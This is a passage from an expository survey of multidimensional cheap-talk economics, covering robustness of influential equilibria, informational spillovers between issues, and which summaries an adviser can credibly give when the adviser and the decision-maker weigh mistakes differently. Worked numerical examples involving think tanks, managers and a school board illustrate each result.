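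With more reforms, the think tank can limit its advice to those it values most. Suppose there are ten, each with a benefit that is uniform between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the think tank values reform 1 at 1, reform 2 at 2, and so on up to 10. The lawmaker would reject a reform chosen at random, because its expected benefit is only 0.5. The best of any three has an expected benefit of 0.75, so the think tank can recommend only reforms 8, 9 and 10. It names the one with the highest benefit 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, which lowers the expected benefit to exactly 0.7. The lawmaker always adopts reform 8 when the think tank recommends it, but he adopts reform 9 only eight times in nine and reform 10 only eight times in ten, so every recommendation is worth 8 to the think tank on average.

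An adviser whose preferences don't depend on the facts can be credible even on a single issue, provided she doesn't always want the client to choose a higher amount. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells. If the client's ideal holding is uniform between 0 and 1 and he already holds 1/2, the broker can credibly tell him whether to hold more or less. Both messages lead to trades of the same size, so she has no reason to lie. Her advice is credible only if she likes the resulting outcomes equally. With several issues and continuous preferences, such outcomes always exist, which is why Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem holds so widely.

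### Why indifference is fragile

The news network tells the truth because it gains nothing by lying, but it would lose nothing by lying either. The manager who ranked her two projects had a stronger reason to be truthful, since a false ranking would have left her worse off. If her preferences had differed slightly from those assumed, she would usually have given the same ranking.

Suppose the network's weight on the first scandal is w instead of 4. If the audience still responds as before, playing up the first scandal is worth 0.12 × (w − 4) more to the network than playing up the second. A network with a weight of 4.01 will play up the first scandal whatever it knows, and one with 3.99 will play up the second. The audience then learns something about the network's motives from the message, but nothing about the scandals. Turning the line does not help, because each line works for only one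 weight. If the audience thinks w could be any number in some range, however narrow, the chance that w is exactly the weight the line requires is zero.

Diehl and Kuzmics (2014), in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, prove that in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, any small uncertainty about the adviser's motives leaves only babbling equilibria, in which the advice conveys no information. The proof requires that no two possible motives make the adviser indifferent between the same two estimates. This holds when the motives differ in the weights they place on two issues.

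Chakraborty and Harbaugh had already found more encouraging results for audiences unsure of an adviser's motives. Some influential advice survives if there are fewer possible motives than issues. For example, a car magazine may favour one of two manufacturers, and its readers may not know which. If it reports on three models, the Borsuk-Ulam theorem shows that some comparison leaves both kinds of magazine indifferent. Advice on two issues usually survives, too, if one particular motive is likely enough. The audience then takes into account that a few networks always say the same thing.

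These findings assume that some exact motive has a positive probability, so they do not contradict Diehl and Kuzmics. If the audience instead thought a hundred different weights were equally likely, a single dividing line could suit only one of them, and 99 networks in 100 would ignore the facts. A published commission schedule might reveal a salesperson's exact financial motives, but not a slight personal preference for one product. For most advisers, a continuous range of motives is the more realistic assumption.

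However, a network with a weight of 4.01 gains only 0.0012 by lying, when its payoff can range from 0 to 5. If every possible weight is between 3.99 and 4.01 and the network dislikes lying by more than 0.0012, the original equilibrium survives. Diehl and Kuzmics find that a slight aversion to lying removes some influential equilibria but makes others robust to uncertainty about preferences. Whether a small departure from indifference helps therefore depends on what kind it is.

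### When a slight concern for the facts helps

Suppose the think tank values the second reform at 2.01 instead of 2 when that reform is the good one. When the first reform is good, both recommendations are still worth 1 to the think tank. When the second is good, recommending it is worth 1.005, so the think tank now strictly prefers to tell the truth. If it instead valued the second reform at 1.99 when that reform was good, it would recommend the first, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The equilibrium in this example therefore survives a slight shift in the think tank's preferences toward the lawmaker's, but not a slight shift away from them.

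The think tank must still be indifferent when the first reform is good, but the lawmaker can now keep it indifferent. If think tanks differ slightly and privately in how much they like the second reform, he can adjust how often he adopts that reform until the keenest third recommend it falsely and the rest tell the truth. This works as long as the differences are small compared with the think tank's sympathy.

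Other equilibria in the same example do not survive. The think tank could also send both messages in both states, leaving the lawmaker 3/4 sure of whichever reform it names. For its payoff to lie between 0 and 1, it must be indifferent between the messages in both states. To keep it indifferent when the first reform is good, the lawmaker must adopt the second exactly half as often as the first. To keep it indifferent when the second is good and worth 2.01, he must adopt the second slightly less than half as often. He can meet both conditions only by never adopting either reform. *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) finds that the only payoffs in this example that survive are 0, from babbling, and 1, the best the think tank can get.

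A later version, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2024), proves that when there are two possible states, some equilibrium that gives the adviser her best payoff always survives if her preferences come to depend slightly on the state. "Survives" here means that a similar equilibrium exists for some range of preferences arbitrarily close to the original ones. It need not exist for all nearby preferences, and the think tank's equilibrium does not, since hostility destroys it.

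Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication*, allows any finite number of states and actions, as well as private variation in the adviser's preferences. He first extends the negative result to this setting, showing that an adviser generally cannot persuade the decision-maker of anything if her preferences don't depend on the state and are even slightly private. He then shows which equilibria can survive if her preferences depend on the state in some way. His test uses a graph with a dot for every state and every message, and a link from each state to each message the adviser sometimes sends in it. Under mild conditions, an equilibrium can survive only if the graph contains no closed loop. In the think tank's best equilibrium, three links form a chain. When the think tank sends both messages in both states, four links form a loop, which imposes one condition too many.

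The adviser's concern for the facts must also be of the right kind. Barton proves that every action the decision-maker takes is one he could have chosen without advice if the adviser is slightly opposed to his interests. Sympathy helps the broker, whose client moves gradually between buying and selling, but it can hurt someone selling increasingly expensive insurance policies. The seller must sometimes recommend too much cover to persuade the buyer, and a sympathetic seller may be unwilling to do so. In the 2024 draft of *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, Barton finds that an aversion to lying preserves only simple patterns, in which the adviser lies in just one state or only one message is ever a lie.

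The decision-maker may also know something that the adviser does not. In *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) assume that the adviser's preferences are known exactly and do not depend on the state, but they give the decision-maker a little private information. With two possible states, they prove that the adviser's best equilibrium survives if and only if it reveals nothing or sometimes reveals one of the states for certain. The think tank's advice meets this condition too, because it recommends the first reform only when that reform is good.

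Arieli and colleagues also give an example in which the decision-maker's private information lowers the adviser's best payoff. The adviser gets 3 from one policy, 4 from another and 1 if the decision-maker adopts neither. He adopts a policy if he is at least 60% sure that it is right, and the most she can get by advising him is 3. They then add a third policy, which is worth nothing to her and which he would choose if he were at least 80% sure of the first state. Revealing that state would now lead him to choose the third policy, so both of her messages must leave him in doubt. She can still get 3 if he has no private information, but not if he has even a little. If he has a single weak signal that is equally reliable in both states, she can still get 2.

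None of these results on slight state-dependence or private information covers the scandal example, in which the facts can lie anywhere on a map, but a direct calculation is possible there. Suppose the network wants the estimates to exceed the truth by (4t, t), where t is very large, and dislikes departures from this in proportion to the squared distance. Its preferences are then almost state-independent, with weights of 4 and 1. The network is indifferent between two estimates only when the facts lie on a line at right angles to the step from one estimate to the other. That step must be almost at right angles to (4, 1), because otherwise the large bias would make the network prefer the same estimate whatever the facts. The dividing line must therefore have a slope of about 1/4 instead of 0.359.

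Only two such lines produce the right estimates. One rises from about 0.10 to 0.35 across the map, and the other from about 0.65 to 0.90. Rotating a line produces infinitely many two-message equilibria, but a very slight concern for accuracy eliminates all except these two, so the line through the centre does not survive. These two can also survive uncertainty about the network's weights, provided that it is small compared with the concern for accuracy. Other distributions of the facts may be less favourable. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the temptation to lie always shrinks towards zero as the biases grow in a fixed ratio, but Levy and Razin's result means that it need not disappear.

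## How a bias on one issue distorts advice on another

The manager who wanted extra money but agreed with the firm about time could be honest about the schedule because the two needs were unrelated. If long projects also tend to cost more, her report on the schedule affects the budget too, so she has a reason to exaggerate how long the project will take. This is called an informational spillover, where a message about one issue changes what the decision-maker believes, and therefore does, about another.

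Levy and Razin argued in a 2004 working paper that advice on several issues almost always becomes worthless once the adviser is biased enough. In their 2007 *Econometrica* comment, they claimed only that spillovers limit communication. The weaker claim holds, but the stronger one depends on a condition that the model does not impose.

### A biased answer to a neutral question

An invented example shows where the distortion comes from. A project needs money θ₁ and time θ₂, each measured in standard deviations from its average, so both have mean 0 and variance 1. The two needs are jointly normal with correlation r, so a firm that knows the time needed expects the project to need rθ₂ in money. The manager wants b more money than the project needs, but she has no bias about time. She cares equally about the two issues, and the firm asks her only about time.

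If the firm believes her report m, it sets the schedule at m and the budget at rm. Her loss is then

(m − θ₂)² + (rm − θ₁ − b)²,

and the report that minimises it is

m = (θ₂ + rθ₁ + rb)/(1 + r²).

Both needs average zero, so honest reports would too, but her reports average rb/(1 + r²). With r = 0.5 and b = 1, she overstates the time by 0.4 standard deviations on average to raise the budget by 0.2. The overstatement is zero when r = 0 and never exceeds half of b, because a schedule longer than the project needs hurts her too. If the correlation is negative, she understates the time instead.

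At this level of bias, a firm that believes her does almost as well as it would if she reported the time honestly. Its expected loss over both issues is 0.8 instead of 0.75, because her slanted report also reflects what she knows about the money. If she said nothing, the loss would be 2. At a bias of 3, believing her leads to a loss of 2.4, so the firm would do better to ignore her. But a firm that knows her bias will subtract 0.4 from her report, she will add another 0.4 in response, and the spiral of exaggeration and discounting will begin even though they agree on this issue.

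Coarser messages can stop the spiral, as they did on a single issue, but they can no longer be about time alone. If one of two messages raises the firm's estimate of the time, it also raises the estimate of the money, so the manager considers both needs when she chooses a message. When the needs are normally distributed, the only two-message equilibria are about the sum of the two needs or the difference between them, and messages about the sum are more informative. The results for a correlation of 0.5 are as follows.

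| Bias on money | How often she reports a low total | Reduction in the firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% of cases | 21% |
| 2 | 0.5% of cases | 3% |
| 3 | 0.01% of cases | 0.1% |

If the needs were uncorrelated, she could report the time exactly, and the firm's loss would fall by half at any bias. With the correlation, a larger bias makes her admit to a low total only when both needs are extremely low. The equilibrium still exists at any bias, because a normal distribution has no lowest value, so some projects are always cheap and quick enough for her to admit it. At a bias of 3, she admits to a low total in only about one project in 9,400.

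### Why a large bias puts every action on one line

The general argument starts from a limit on how far apart two actions can be in the direction the adviser is pushing. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, state the limit for an adviser who weighs the issues equally. Take two actions, a and a′, that her messages can bring about. In equilibrium, a is the average of the states in which she chooses it. Her preference for a over a′ changes at a constant rate across the map, so if she prefers a in all those states, she also prefers it when the state is exactly a. Action a then misses her ideal by b, and action a′ misses it by a′ − a − b, so |b|² ≤ |a′ − a − b|². The same reasoning applies with the two actions exchanged, and together the inequalities give

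2|b · (a′ − a)| ≤ |a′ − a|².

With the single budget from the beginning, the two messages always led to budgets 1/2 apart, so the inequality becomes 2b ≤ 1/2, which gives the familiar limit b ≤ 1/4.

With two issues, the actions can be far apart and still satisfy the inequality, as long as the step between them is nearly at right angles to the bias. On a map one unit on each side, no two actions are more than 1.41 apart. If the bias vector has a length of 10, the step between any two actions must therefore lie within about four degrees of the agreement direction.

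Levy and Razin prove a version that allows unequal weights. As the bias grows in a fixed ratio, all the actions approach a single line in the agreement direction. The slope of this line depends on the weights as well as the biases, and the line passes through the action the decision-maker would take without advice, because the actions must average to that action. The states in which the adviser is indifferent between two actions also form a line, which turns towards the conflict direction as the bias grows. Her messages therefore divide the map into strips that run in the conflict direction.

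Levy and Razin compare a strongly biased adviser to someone with lexicographic preferences, who ranks options on one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. The adviser first asks which action goes further in the direction she wants. She uses the facts to choose between two actions only if they are equal in that respect.

The average state in every strip has to fall on the line of actions. Otherwise, one message would move the decision-maker further in the conflict direction than another, and the adviser would always send it. In the example with money and time, the conflict direction is east and the strips are horizontal bands. With no correlation, the average need for money is the same in every band. With a positive correlation, the average need for money is greater in bands higher on the map, so a strongly biased manager would nearly always claim to be in the highest band.

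If the adviser is biased on both issues, the condition requires her position on the map in the conflict direction to be unrelated, on average, to her position in the agreement direction. Two independent needs can fail this condition. Independent normal needs with equal variances meet it for any bias vector, because their distribution looks the same from every angle. Kazıklı and colleagues studied advisers who report a weighted sum of two independent facts with the same distribution. They found that, depending on the bias vector, an equilibrium with such reports can require the distribution to be normal, or at least symmetric.

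The distortion arises from how the decision-maker reacts to advice in the direction where interests conflict. A commitment not to react in that direction would remove it, and a second adviser who supplies the missing information could too. *Authority and Information Acquisition in Cheap Talk with Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2019) finds that delegating one of the decisions can also help.

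### The claim that advice almost never survives

Levy and Razin draw what they call a reaction curve to find out when the averages fall on the line of actions. The curve is made up of the average state on each line across the map in the conflict direction. If it coincides with the line of actions, the adviser can divide the map into strips however she likes.

If the curve crosses the line only once, no division works. Wherever she cuts the map, at least one part lies entirely to one side of the crossing, so its average must be off the line. This happens with the correlated needs, where the reaction curve slopes steadily towards more money as the time increases and crosses the line of actions only at the average project. If the curve crosses several times, a few cuts may work.

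In the working paper, Levy and Razin call this averaging requirement "problem B". They combine it with "problem A", which requires every boundary between strips to lie halfway between the actions on either side, measured in the agreement direction. Problem A is the same as Crawford and Sobel's single-issue problem with no bias, and it has a countable set of solutions. It depends only on the distribution of positions in the agreement direction, while problem B also depends on the reaction curve.

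It would therefore be a coincidence if one set of boundaries solved both problems. Levy and Razin suppose that one does, then slightly change the probabilities inside one strip, which moves the reaction curve there without changing how likely each strip is. The average in that strip moves, the average over the whole map moves less, and the averages in the other strips don't move. The old boundaries no longer solve problem B, and any new solution lies slightly to one side of the old one. The solutions to problem A have not moved, so the two problems no longer share a solution. Levy and Razin conclude that influential equilibria at large biases depend on "knife-edge assumptions".

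The conclusion does not follow, because the halfway condition is not necessary. With equal weights, the adviser is indifferent at the midpoint between two actions only if the step from one to the other is exactly at right angles to her bias. A larger bias brings the step closer to a right angle, but it also makes her care more about any remaining deviation. These effects offset each other, so the boundary can stay away from the midpoint however large the bias becomes.

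One of Levy and Razin's examples can be extended to show how a bias on one issue distorts advice on another. They use biases of 0.4 and 0.3 on two independent, uniformly distributed issues to illustrate what they call bundling. Each bias is above 1/4, so advice on either issue alone would be babbling, but the adviser can still credibly compare the two issues. (The actions they print fit the two biases in reverse order.) They present this as an equilibrium for low levels of conflict.

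The manager who ranked her two projects with a constant adjustment of $255,000 can still give credible advice if both her biases are multiplied by 100. She then wants an extra $40 million for the first project and $30 million for the second, though each needs between $1 million and $2 million. She can credibly say whether the second project's need is above or below a threshold. With needs and budgets measured in millions of dollars above $1 million, that threshold is now 0.36 plus three-quarters of the first project's need. The second project's need is above it in 28% of cases, and the firm then budgets 0.29 for the first project and 0.79 for the second. Otherwise, it budgets 0.58 and 0.39. The firm's expected loss is 0.059 per project, almost exactly what it was at the original biases. The boundary passes 0.09 above the midpoint between the two pairs of budgets, and it would stay about there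 if the biases were a thousand times larger.

According to Kazıklı and colleagues, Sémirat proved in 2019 that an adviser choosing between two messages can convey information about two uniformly distributed issues, whatever her bias vector is.

The theorem in the published comment is consistent with these examples. It drops the halfway condition and limits the number of actions instead of ruling them out. The comment assumes lexicographic preferences, and Levy and Razin's *Supplement to “On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk”* (2007) extends the result to a broad family of preferences in which the adviser has an ideal action and dislikes departures from it. If the reaction curve meets the conditions for k crossings, then for any small probability ε, once the bias is large enough, every equilibrium has a set of at most k actions whose total probability is more than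 1 − ε.

With one crossing, the decision-maker almost always takes the same action, as in the example with correlated needs. The supplement sets aside a small probability because it also covers facts without upper or lower limits. On a bounded map, a single crossing eliminates influential advice completely once the bias is large enough. For the manager who wants $40 million and $30 million, the curve crosses three times, so the theorem allows up to three actions that matter.

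### How different the issues can be

Levy and Razin's other examples show how much the outcome depends on the adviser's weights and the shape of the map. On the square, with equal biases and equal weights, the reaction curve coincides with the line of actions. This is the case where the manager could report the exact difference between money and time, using infinitely many messages, at any level of bias. If the biases are equal but the weights differ, the line of actions tilts while the reaction curve stays where it is. The two cross only once, and no influential equilibrium exists at large biases.

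The second map is a disc on which every point is equally likely. Along any line across the disc, the average state is the midpoint, so the reaction curve is a straight line through the centre at right angles to the conflict direction. If the adviser weights the two issues equally, this line is also the line of actions, and she can report her exact position along it whichever way her bias points. If she is biased on both issues and her weights differ at all, the two lines cross once, and a large enough bias prevents her from giving any credible advice.

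Levy and Razin warn that the symmetric square is a misleading model for applications, because results with equal biases and weights do not carry over to other cases. The square is unusual, as they say, but equal biases are also the case in which unequal weights harm communication most. On the square, a direct calculation from the averaging condition gives the range of weights for which some advice remains credible however large the biases are.

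| Second bias as a share of the first | Weight on the first issue relative to the second |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 to 1.47 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 to 1.38 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 to 1.22 |
| 9/10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1 | exactly 1 |

Near the lower end of each range, the adviser very rarely sends one of the two messages, so the advice is worth little. In the middle, the advice is worth about as much as it was to the firm in the previous example. Outside these ranges, when the biases are large, the only equilibrium is babbling. Except when the biases are equal, neither success nor failure on this map depends on the biases having exact values.

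That exception explains why the working paper seems to contradict the earlier finding that rankings stay credible despite small differences between the issues. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe the two results as complementary and note that they differ in the order of their quantifiers. They fix the size of the bias and ask how different the issues can be, whereas Levy and Razin fix the difference and let the bias grow.

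The corner of the map where the first project needs the least and the second needs the most shows how the two results fit together. Suppose that the manager has the same bias b on both projects but cares more about the first. If she will not say "the second needs more" even in that corner, where it is most obviously true, she will never say it. There, the truth would bring budgets of 0 and 1, while saying nothing would leave both at 1/2. Silence changes her loss by 1/4 − b on the first project and by 1/4 + b on the second, before weighting. She therefore admits the truth only if the ratio of her weights is below

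(4b + 1)/(4b − 1).

This formula gives the limits reported by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 3 at a bias of 1/2 and 5/3 at a bias of 1. The limit falls to 1.29 at a bias of 2 and 1.05 at a bias of 10. So at any given bias, a comparison works if the weights are similar enough. But if the first project matters 10% more to her than the second, the comparison fails once her bias exceeds 5.25, or $5.25 million.

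### Almost indifferent advisers

The news network, whose preferences did not depend on the facts, could always say something credible. An adviser with an enormous bias hardly cares about the facts either, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that her preferences approach those of such a network as her biases grow in a fixed ratio. These results seem hard to reconcile with Levy and Razin's examples of failure.

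Suppose the manager's bias is 10 on both projects and the first matters twice as much to her. Her preferences are then close to those of a network with the payoff 2a₁ + a₂. Such a network could credibly say which side of a line the facts are on if the line passed through the centre of the map with a slope of about 0.65. The manager, however, is not quite indifferent between the two messages. If the firm responded as it would to the network, she would choose between them by which project needed more, so her dividing line would have a slope of 1. She would lie whenever the facts were between the two lines.

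The manager would gain at most 0.15 from lying, while her total loss is around 300. But once the firm allows for these lies, it treats her message as a plain ranking, and she then gains much more by always ranking the first project higher. A possible gain of about one two-thousandth of her loss is therefore enough to break the equilibrium. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's limit result treats a gain this small as negligible, and a manager with even a mild dislike of lying might forgo it. In Levy and Razin's model she has no such dislike, so she lies for any gain, however small.

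The equilibria that do survive at large biases work only if the firm knows the biases very precisely. Suppose the firm believes that the manager wants an extra $40 million for the first project and $30 million for the second, but she actually wants an extra $41 million for the first. If the firm responds as before, she will never say that the second project's need is above the threshold, even when it is, so a 2.5% error in the firm's estimate of one bias makes her advice worthless.

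## Summaries when adviser and decision-maker weigh mistakes differently

When the manager had no bias but could report only the difference between the two needs, she slanted her report to get the budget closer to what the project needed. Any adviser who has to summarise may do the same. A manager may know dozens of facts about a project, while the owner of the firm has time for two or three figures, and they may disagree about which figures he should hear.

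In *Communicating About Endogenous Issues*, Lipnowski and Ravid work out which summaries are credible when the adviser and decision-maker weigh mistakes differently. Credibility depends on the adviser's priorities and on how the facts are related, but not on the decision-maker's priorities.

### One figure for two issues

Suppose the owner sets budgets for two products and the manager knows what each one needs. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the needs, measured from their averages, and let e₁ and e₂ be the gaps between the budgets and the needs. Each party's loss is a weighted sum of e₁², e₂² and e₁e₂. The manager's loss is e′Se and the owner's is e′Re, where e is the two gaps written as a column, e′ is the same gaps written as a row, and the matrices S and R contain the manager's and owner's weights. The matrix V contains the variances and covariance of the needs.

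The manager reports a single number, m. The owner chooses a direction d before hearing the report, and then sets the budgets at m times d. With d = (1, 1) he changes both budgets by m, and with d = (1, 0) he changes only the first. This restricts the owner strongly, because he can respond to m only in proportion to its size.

The manager chooses the m that minimises (md − θ)′S(md − θ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

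d′S(md − θ) = 0, and therefore m = d′Sθ/(d′Sd).

The owner's best response is to set each budget at the level that a linear regression on m would predict. R drops out here, because the best estimate of a need is the same however much he cares about it. The predictions are proportional to the covariances between m and the two needs, and these are VSd/(d′Sd). They point in the direction d only if

VSd = kd

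for some number k. In the language of linear algebra, d must be an eigenvector of VS. When it is, the size of the owner's response is right too.

The condition combines two requirements on θ − md, the part the manager leaves out. The owner's regression makes this part uncorrelated with the figure. The manager's choice makes d′S(θ − md) zero, which removes the cross term between the figure and the omitted part from her loss, so she cannot use an error in the figure to offset an error in what she omits.

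If the needs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the problem can be drawn on a graph with one axis for each product. The contours of the manager's loss are ellipses centred on the true needs, and the budgets she can bring about lie on a line in the direction d. She picks the point where the smallest possible ellipse touches the line. For the owner's response to be right, that point must also be the closest one on the line to the true needs. This holds for all needs only if the line is parallel to one of the ellipse's two axes, so there are two credible summaries. If the manager cares equally and separately about the two products, the ellipses are circles and she can honestly report any combination.

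With more issues, Lipnowski and Ravid define the adviser's perspective as a way of rewriting the facts as the same number of uncorrelated figures, each with variance 1, that make her loss a weighted sum of the squared errors in those figures. Such a perspective always exists and is unique if the weights all differ. They prove that she can credibly report any selection of figures from her perspective, and that every equilibrium is equivalent to one of these selections. An adviser with ten issues and room for three figures therefore has 120 possible summaries.

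### The total, the difference or the first product

In the paper's main example, the two needs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The owner's loss is 98e₁² + 2e₂², so he cares almost entirely about the first product. The manager's loss is

3e₁² + 3e₂² + 2e₁e₂ = 2(e₁ + e₂)² + (e₁ − e₂)².

The right-hand side shows that she cares more about getting the total right than about how the owner divides it. Since V is the identity matrix here, a direction is credible if S only scales it.

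| Figure reported | Direction d | Sd | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need of the first product | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | No |
| Total | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | Yes, with k = 4 |
| Difference | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | Yes, with k = 2 |

After hearing the total, the owner splits it evenly between the two budgets. After hearing the difference, he sets the budgets apart by that amount and keeps their total at its average. Either report leaves half of the variance of each need unresolved, so his expected loss falls from 100 to 50. The manager gains 4 from reporting the total and 2 from reporting the difference.

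The owner would much rather hear about the first product alone, which would be worth 98 to him. But if he used the manager's figure only to set the first budget, she would report θ₁ + θ₂/3 instead of θ₁. When the second product needs more money than usual, she would inflate the figure for the first to bring the total closer to what she wants.

The inflated figure would still be worth 87.1 to the owner if he could commit to using it for the first budget only. Without that commitment, he would make better use of it by giving the first product 0.9 times m and the second 0.3 times m, since he knows how she arrives at the figure. She would then change her report to suit the new rule, and he would change the rule again. If they keep adjusting in turn, his direction moves from (1, 0) to (3, 1), (5, 3), (9, 7) and so on towards (1, 1), where the manager reports the total.

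Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the decision-maker gains from this kind of commitment for almost all combinations of priorities. Being able to commit to a reporting rule helps the adviser only by letting her choose which equilibrium they play. Her best rule is to report the figures that matter most to her, and doing so is already an equilibrium without commitment.

### Correlated issues

Correlation between the issues changes which summaries are credible. In another of the paper's examples, the head of the teachers' union advises a school board on the curriculum and on teacher staffing. The ideal decisions, θ₁ for the curriculum and θ₂ for staffing, are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and have a positive correlation r. The board puts a weight of 98 on the curriculum and 2 on staffing, while the union head puts 100 on staffing and almost none on the curriculum.

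The adviser cannot credibly report the ideal curriculum. If the board believed her figure m, it would set the curriculum at m and staffing at rm, since the two tend to go together. She would then report θ₂/r to get exactly the staffing she thinks right. With a correlation of 0.5, she would report twice the staffing need as the ideal curriculum.

She can report the ideal staffing, which the board also uses to estimate the curriculum. The direction is almost exactly (r, 1), with k close to 100. This advice reduces the board's expected loss by 98r² + 2.

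The other credible figure is almost exactly θ₁ − rθ₂, the part of the ideal curriculum that staffing does not predict. Because it is uncorrelated with staffing, the board responds by changing only the curriculum. In the limit where the union head does not care about the curriculum, her payoff is the same whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. The figure is then worth 98(1 − r²) to the board. If she cares slightly about the curriculum, the credible figure changes slightly, and the board also moves staffing by a tiny amount in the opposite direction to the curriculum.

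With a correlation of 0.5, the staffing figure is worth 26.5 to the board and the adjusted curriculum figure is worth 73.5. If the correlation is above about 0.7, the board gains more from the staffing figure, even though it cares little about staffing itself.

### Why like-minded advisers are a gamble

Replacing the manager with one who shares the owner's priorities could leave him worse off than with the original manager, when he was sure of 50. A manager whose loss is also 98e₁² + 2e₂² can credibly report either the first product's need, which is worth 98 to him, or the second's, which is worth only 2.

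A figure's squared correlation with a need is the share of that need's variance that the figure accounts for. In the owner's example, a figure is worth 98 times its share for the first need plus 2 times its share for the second. Since the manager's two figures together reveal both needs, their shares for each need add up to 1. So if one figure accounts for more of the variance in the first need, the other must account for less. The following table adds an adviser who falls between the two managers.

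| Adviser's loss | Figures she can report | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 3e₁² + 3e₂² + 2e₁e₂ | θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − θ₂ | 50 or 50 |
| 5e₁² + 2e₂² + 4e₁e₂ | 2θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − 2θ₂ | 78.8 or 21.2 |
| 98e₁² + 2e₂² | θ₁ or θ₂ | 98 or 2 |

The two values always add up to 100. An owner who thinks he is equally likely to hear either figure should therefore expect 50 from any adviser, and his choice of adviser affects only the risk.

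Lipnowski and Ravid call an adviser more "synchronized" with the decision-maker when her figures separate his important issues from his unimportant ones more cleanly. They prove that with a more synchronized adviser, his best equilibrium is better and his worst is worse, whatever weights he attaches to the issues. An adviser can be synchronized with him without sharing his priorities. A manager with weights of 2 on the first product and 98 on the second is as synchronized with the owner as one who shares his weights, because both managers can report each need separately.

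The trade-off is less strict when the number of figures is not half the number of issues. Suppose the company adds a third product, which both the owner and the original manager give a weight of 1,000, and the owner still has time for one figure. The most useful figure is now the third product's need, and either manager can report it. The owner therefore does equally well with either manager in the best equilibrium. The worst equilibrium is worth 50 with the original manager and 2 with the like-minded one, so the original manager is the safer choice.

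An owner who can choose how many figures to hear has another way to protect himself. With two products and a cost of 25 per figure, he would hear both figures from the original manager, for a net gain of 50. With the like-minded manager, if he expected the best equilibrium, he would hear only the figure for the first product, for a net gain of 73. If he expected the worst, he would hear both figures and again gain 50, because a single figure would be about the second product. The owner may therefore listen less to a more like-minded adviser, because one figure from her may be all he needs.

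In *Simple Communication*, Bizzotto and Hancart (2025) study an expert who must compress several facts into one score for a decision-maker. Even though their payoffs are identical, both can end up worse off than if the expert could commit to a score. When the facts are normally distributed, the only linear scores possible in equilibrium are the best and the worst of all linear scores. For two facts, these are the scores given by the condition VSd = kd when S and R are equal.

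The worst score can persist because of how the decision-maker reads it. If the owner takes every figure to be about the second product, he changes only the second budget, so the manager has no way to tell him about the first product.

That equilibrium looks fragile, however, if the parties learn from experience. If the owner mistakenly also changes the first budget by 1% of the figure, the like-minded manager, who cares 49 times as much about the first product, will give the first product's need about half as much weight as the second's in her next figure. Once the owner responds to that figure and she adjusts again, the first need will have 24 times the weight of the second. The same turn-by-turn adjustment led the original manager to the total. In general, it leads to the figure with the highest k, which is the adviser's favourite.

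If people adjust in this way, the owner should want an adviser who shares his weights, because they both prefer the same figure. He should avoid the manager with the reversed weights, who would end up reporting on the second product. The school board would probably hear about staffing, even when the adjusted curriculum figure would be much more useful to it. But turn-by-turn adjustment is only one account of how people reach an equilibrium, and an owner who hires a new adviser for each decision may never get the chance to learn.

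### Adding a bias

So far the adviser has wanted the same budgets as the owner. Lipnowski and Ravid also consider an adviser whose ideal action is θ + b, where b is a constant bias vector, and let the owner choose a default action as well as a direction. The manager's best figure becomes

m = d′S(θ + b)/(d′Sd),

which exceeds the unbiased figure by d′Sb/(d′Sd). This sets off the familiar spiral of exaggeration and discounting. A truthful summary therefore has to satisfy a second condition, d′Sb = 0, as well as VSd = kd. In other words, she must have no bias on the figure she reports, although she may be biased on what she omits.

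Suppose the original manager wants the same extra amount for both products. She can still report the difference, because (1, −1)S(1, 1)′ is zero, but she can't report the total, which she cares about most. If she wants extra money for the first product only, she can report neither figure. Lipnowski and Ravid point out that for most priorities the adviser might have, no summary meets both conditions.

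When the adviser weighs the issues equally, S drops out, and the summary must be perpendicular to the bias and lie along an eigenvector of V. Kazıklı and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for two normally distributed facts without restricting how the decision-maker responds. If the facts are correlated and have equal variances, the biases on the two issues must be equal in size. So a manager who wants the same excess of money and time can report the difference between the needs exactly, whatever their correlation and however large the bias.

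An adviser can still convey some information when the second condition fails. Messages such as "low" and "high" are useful only to a decision-maker who can do more than respond in proportion to a figure. For independent normal needs with equal variances, Kazıklı and colleagues show that an equally weighted adviser can reveal everything at right angles to her bias and also say which of several intervals the remaining figure lies in. There is no upper limit on the number of intervals.

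### How much depends on proportional responses

The restriction on the owner matters more than the restriction on the message. A single number can carry any amount of information if the listener knows how to decode it. For example, if the products need 37 and 62, the manager could alternate the digits and send 3672. An owner who could decode this would learn both needs, and a manager with no bias would have no reason to mislead him. The theory therefore applies to people who lack the time or ability to act on more than a few figures, however much data they receive.

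The restriction is easier to defend when the facts are normally distributed, because the best estimate of each need is then proportional to the figure. The same summaries therefore remain equilibria even if the owner can respond however he likes. Work by Bizzotto and Hancart in a different setting also gives some support for linear summaries. They find that with squared losses and shared payoffs, any equilibrium score must be either linear in the facts or discrete, like a rating with a fixed set of grades.

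Other distributions can undermine honest reporting, because the difference and the total can be uncorrelated without being independent. When most needs are small and a few are very large, for example, a large difference usually goes with a high total. An owner limited to proportional responses cannot use this fact, but a more sophisticated owner would infer a higher total from a larger reported difference. Even an unbiased manager would then exaggerate the difference whenever the total need was high.

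Lipnowski and Ravid also assume that the owner uses every figure he has room for, which rules out babbling. They argue that babbling would end if there were a small chance that the owner had to use all the figures, because the manager would then have a reason to fill them.

A more practical limitation is that the owner must decide how to read the manager's figures before he hears them. If a crisis hits the second product, a manager who normally reports the total can only report a higher total. The owner will then split the extra money evenly, because she has no way to tell him that the increase is for the second product.

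## Two advisers with different biases

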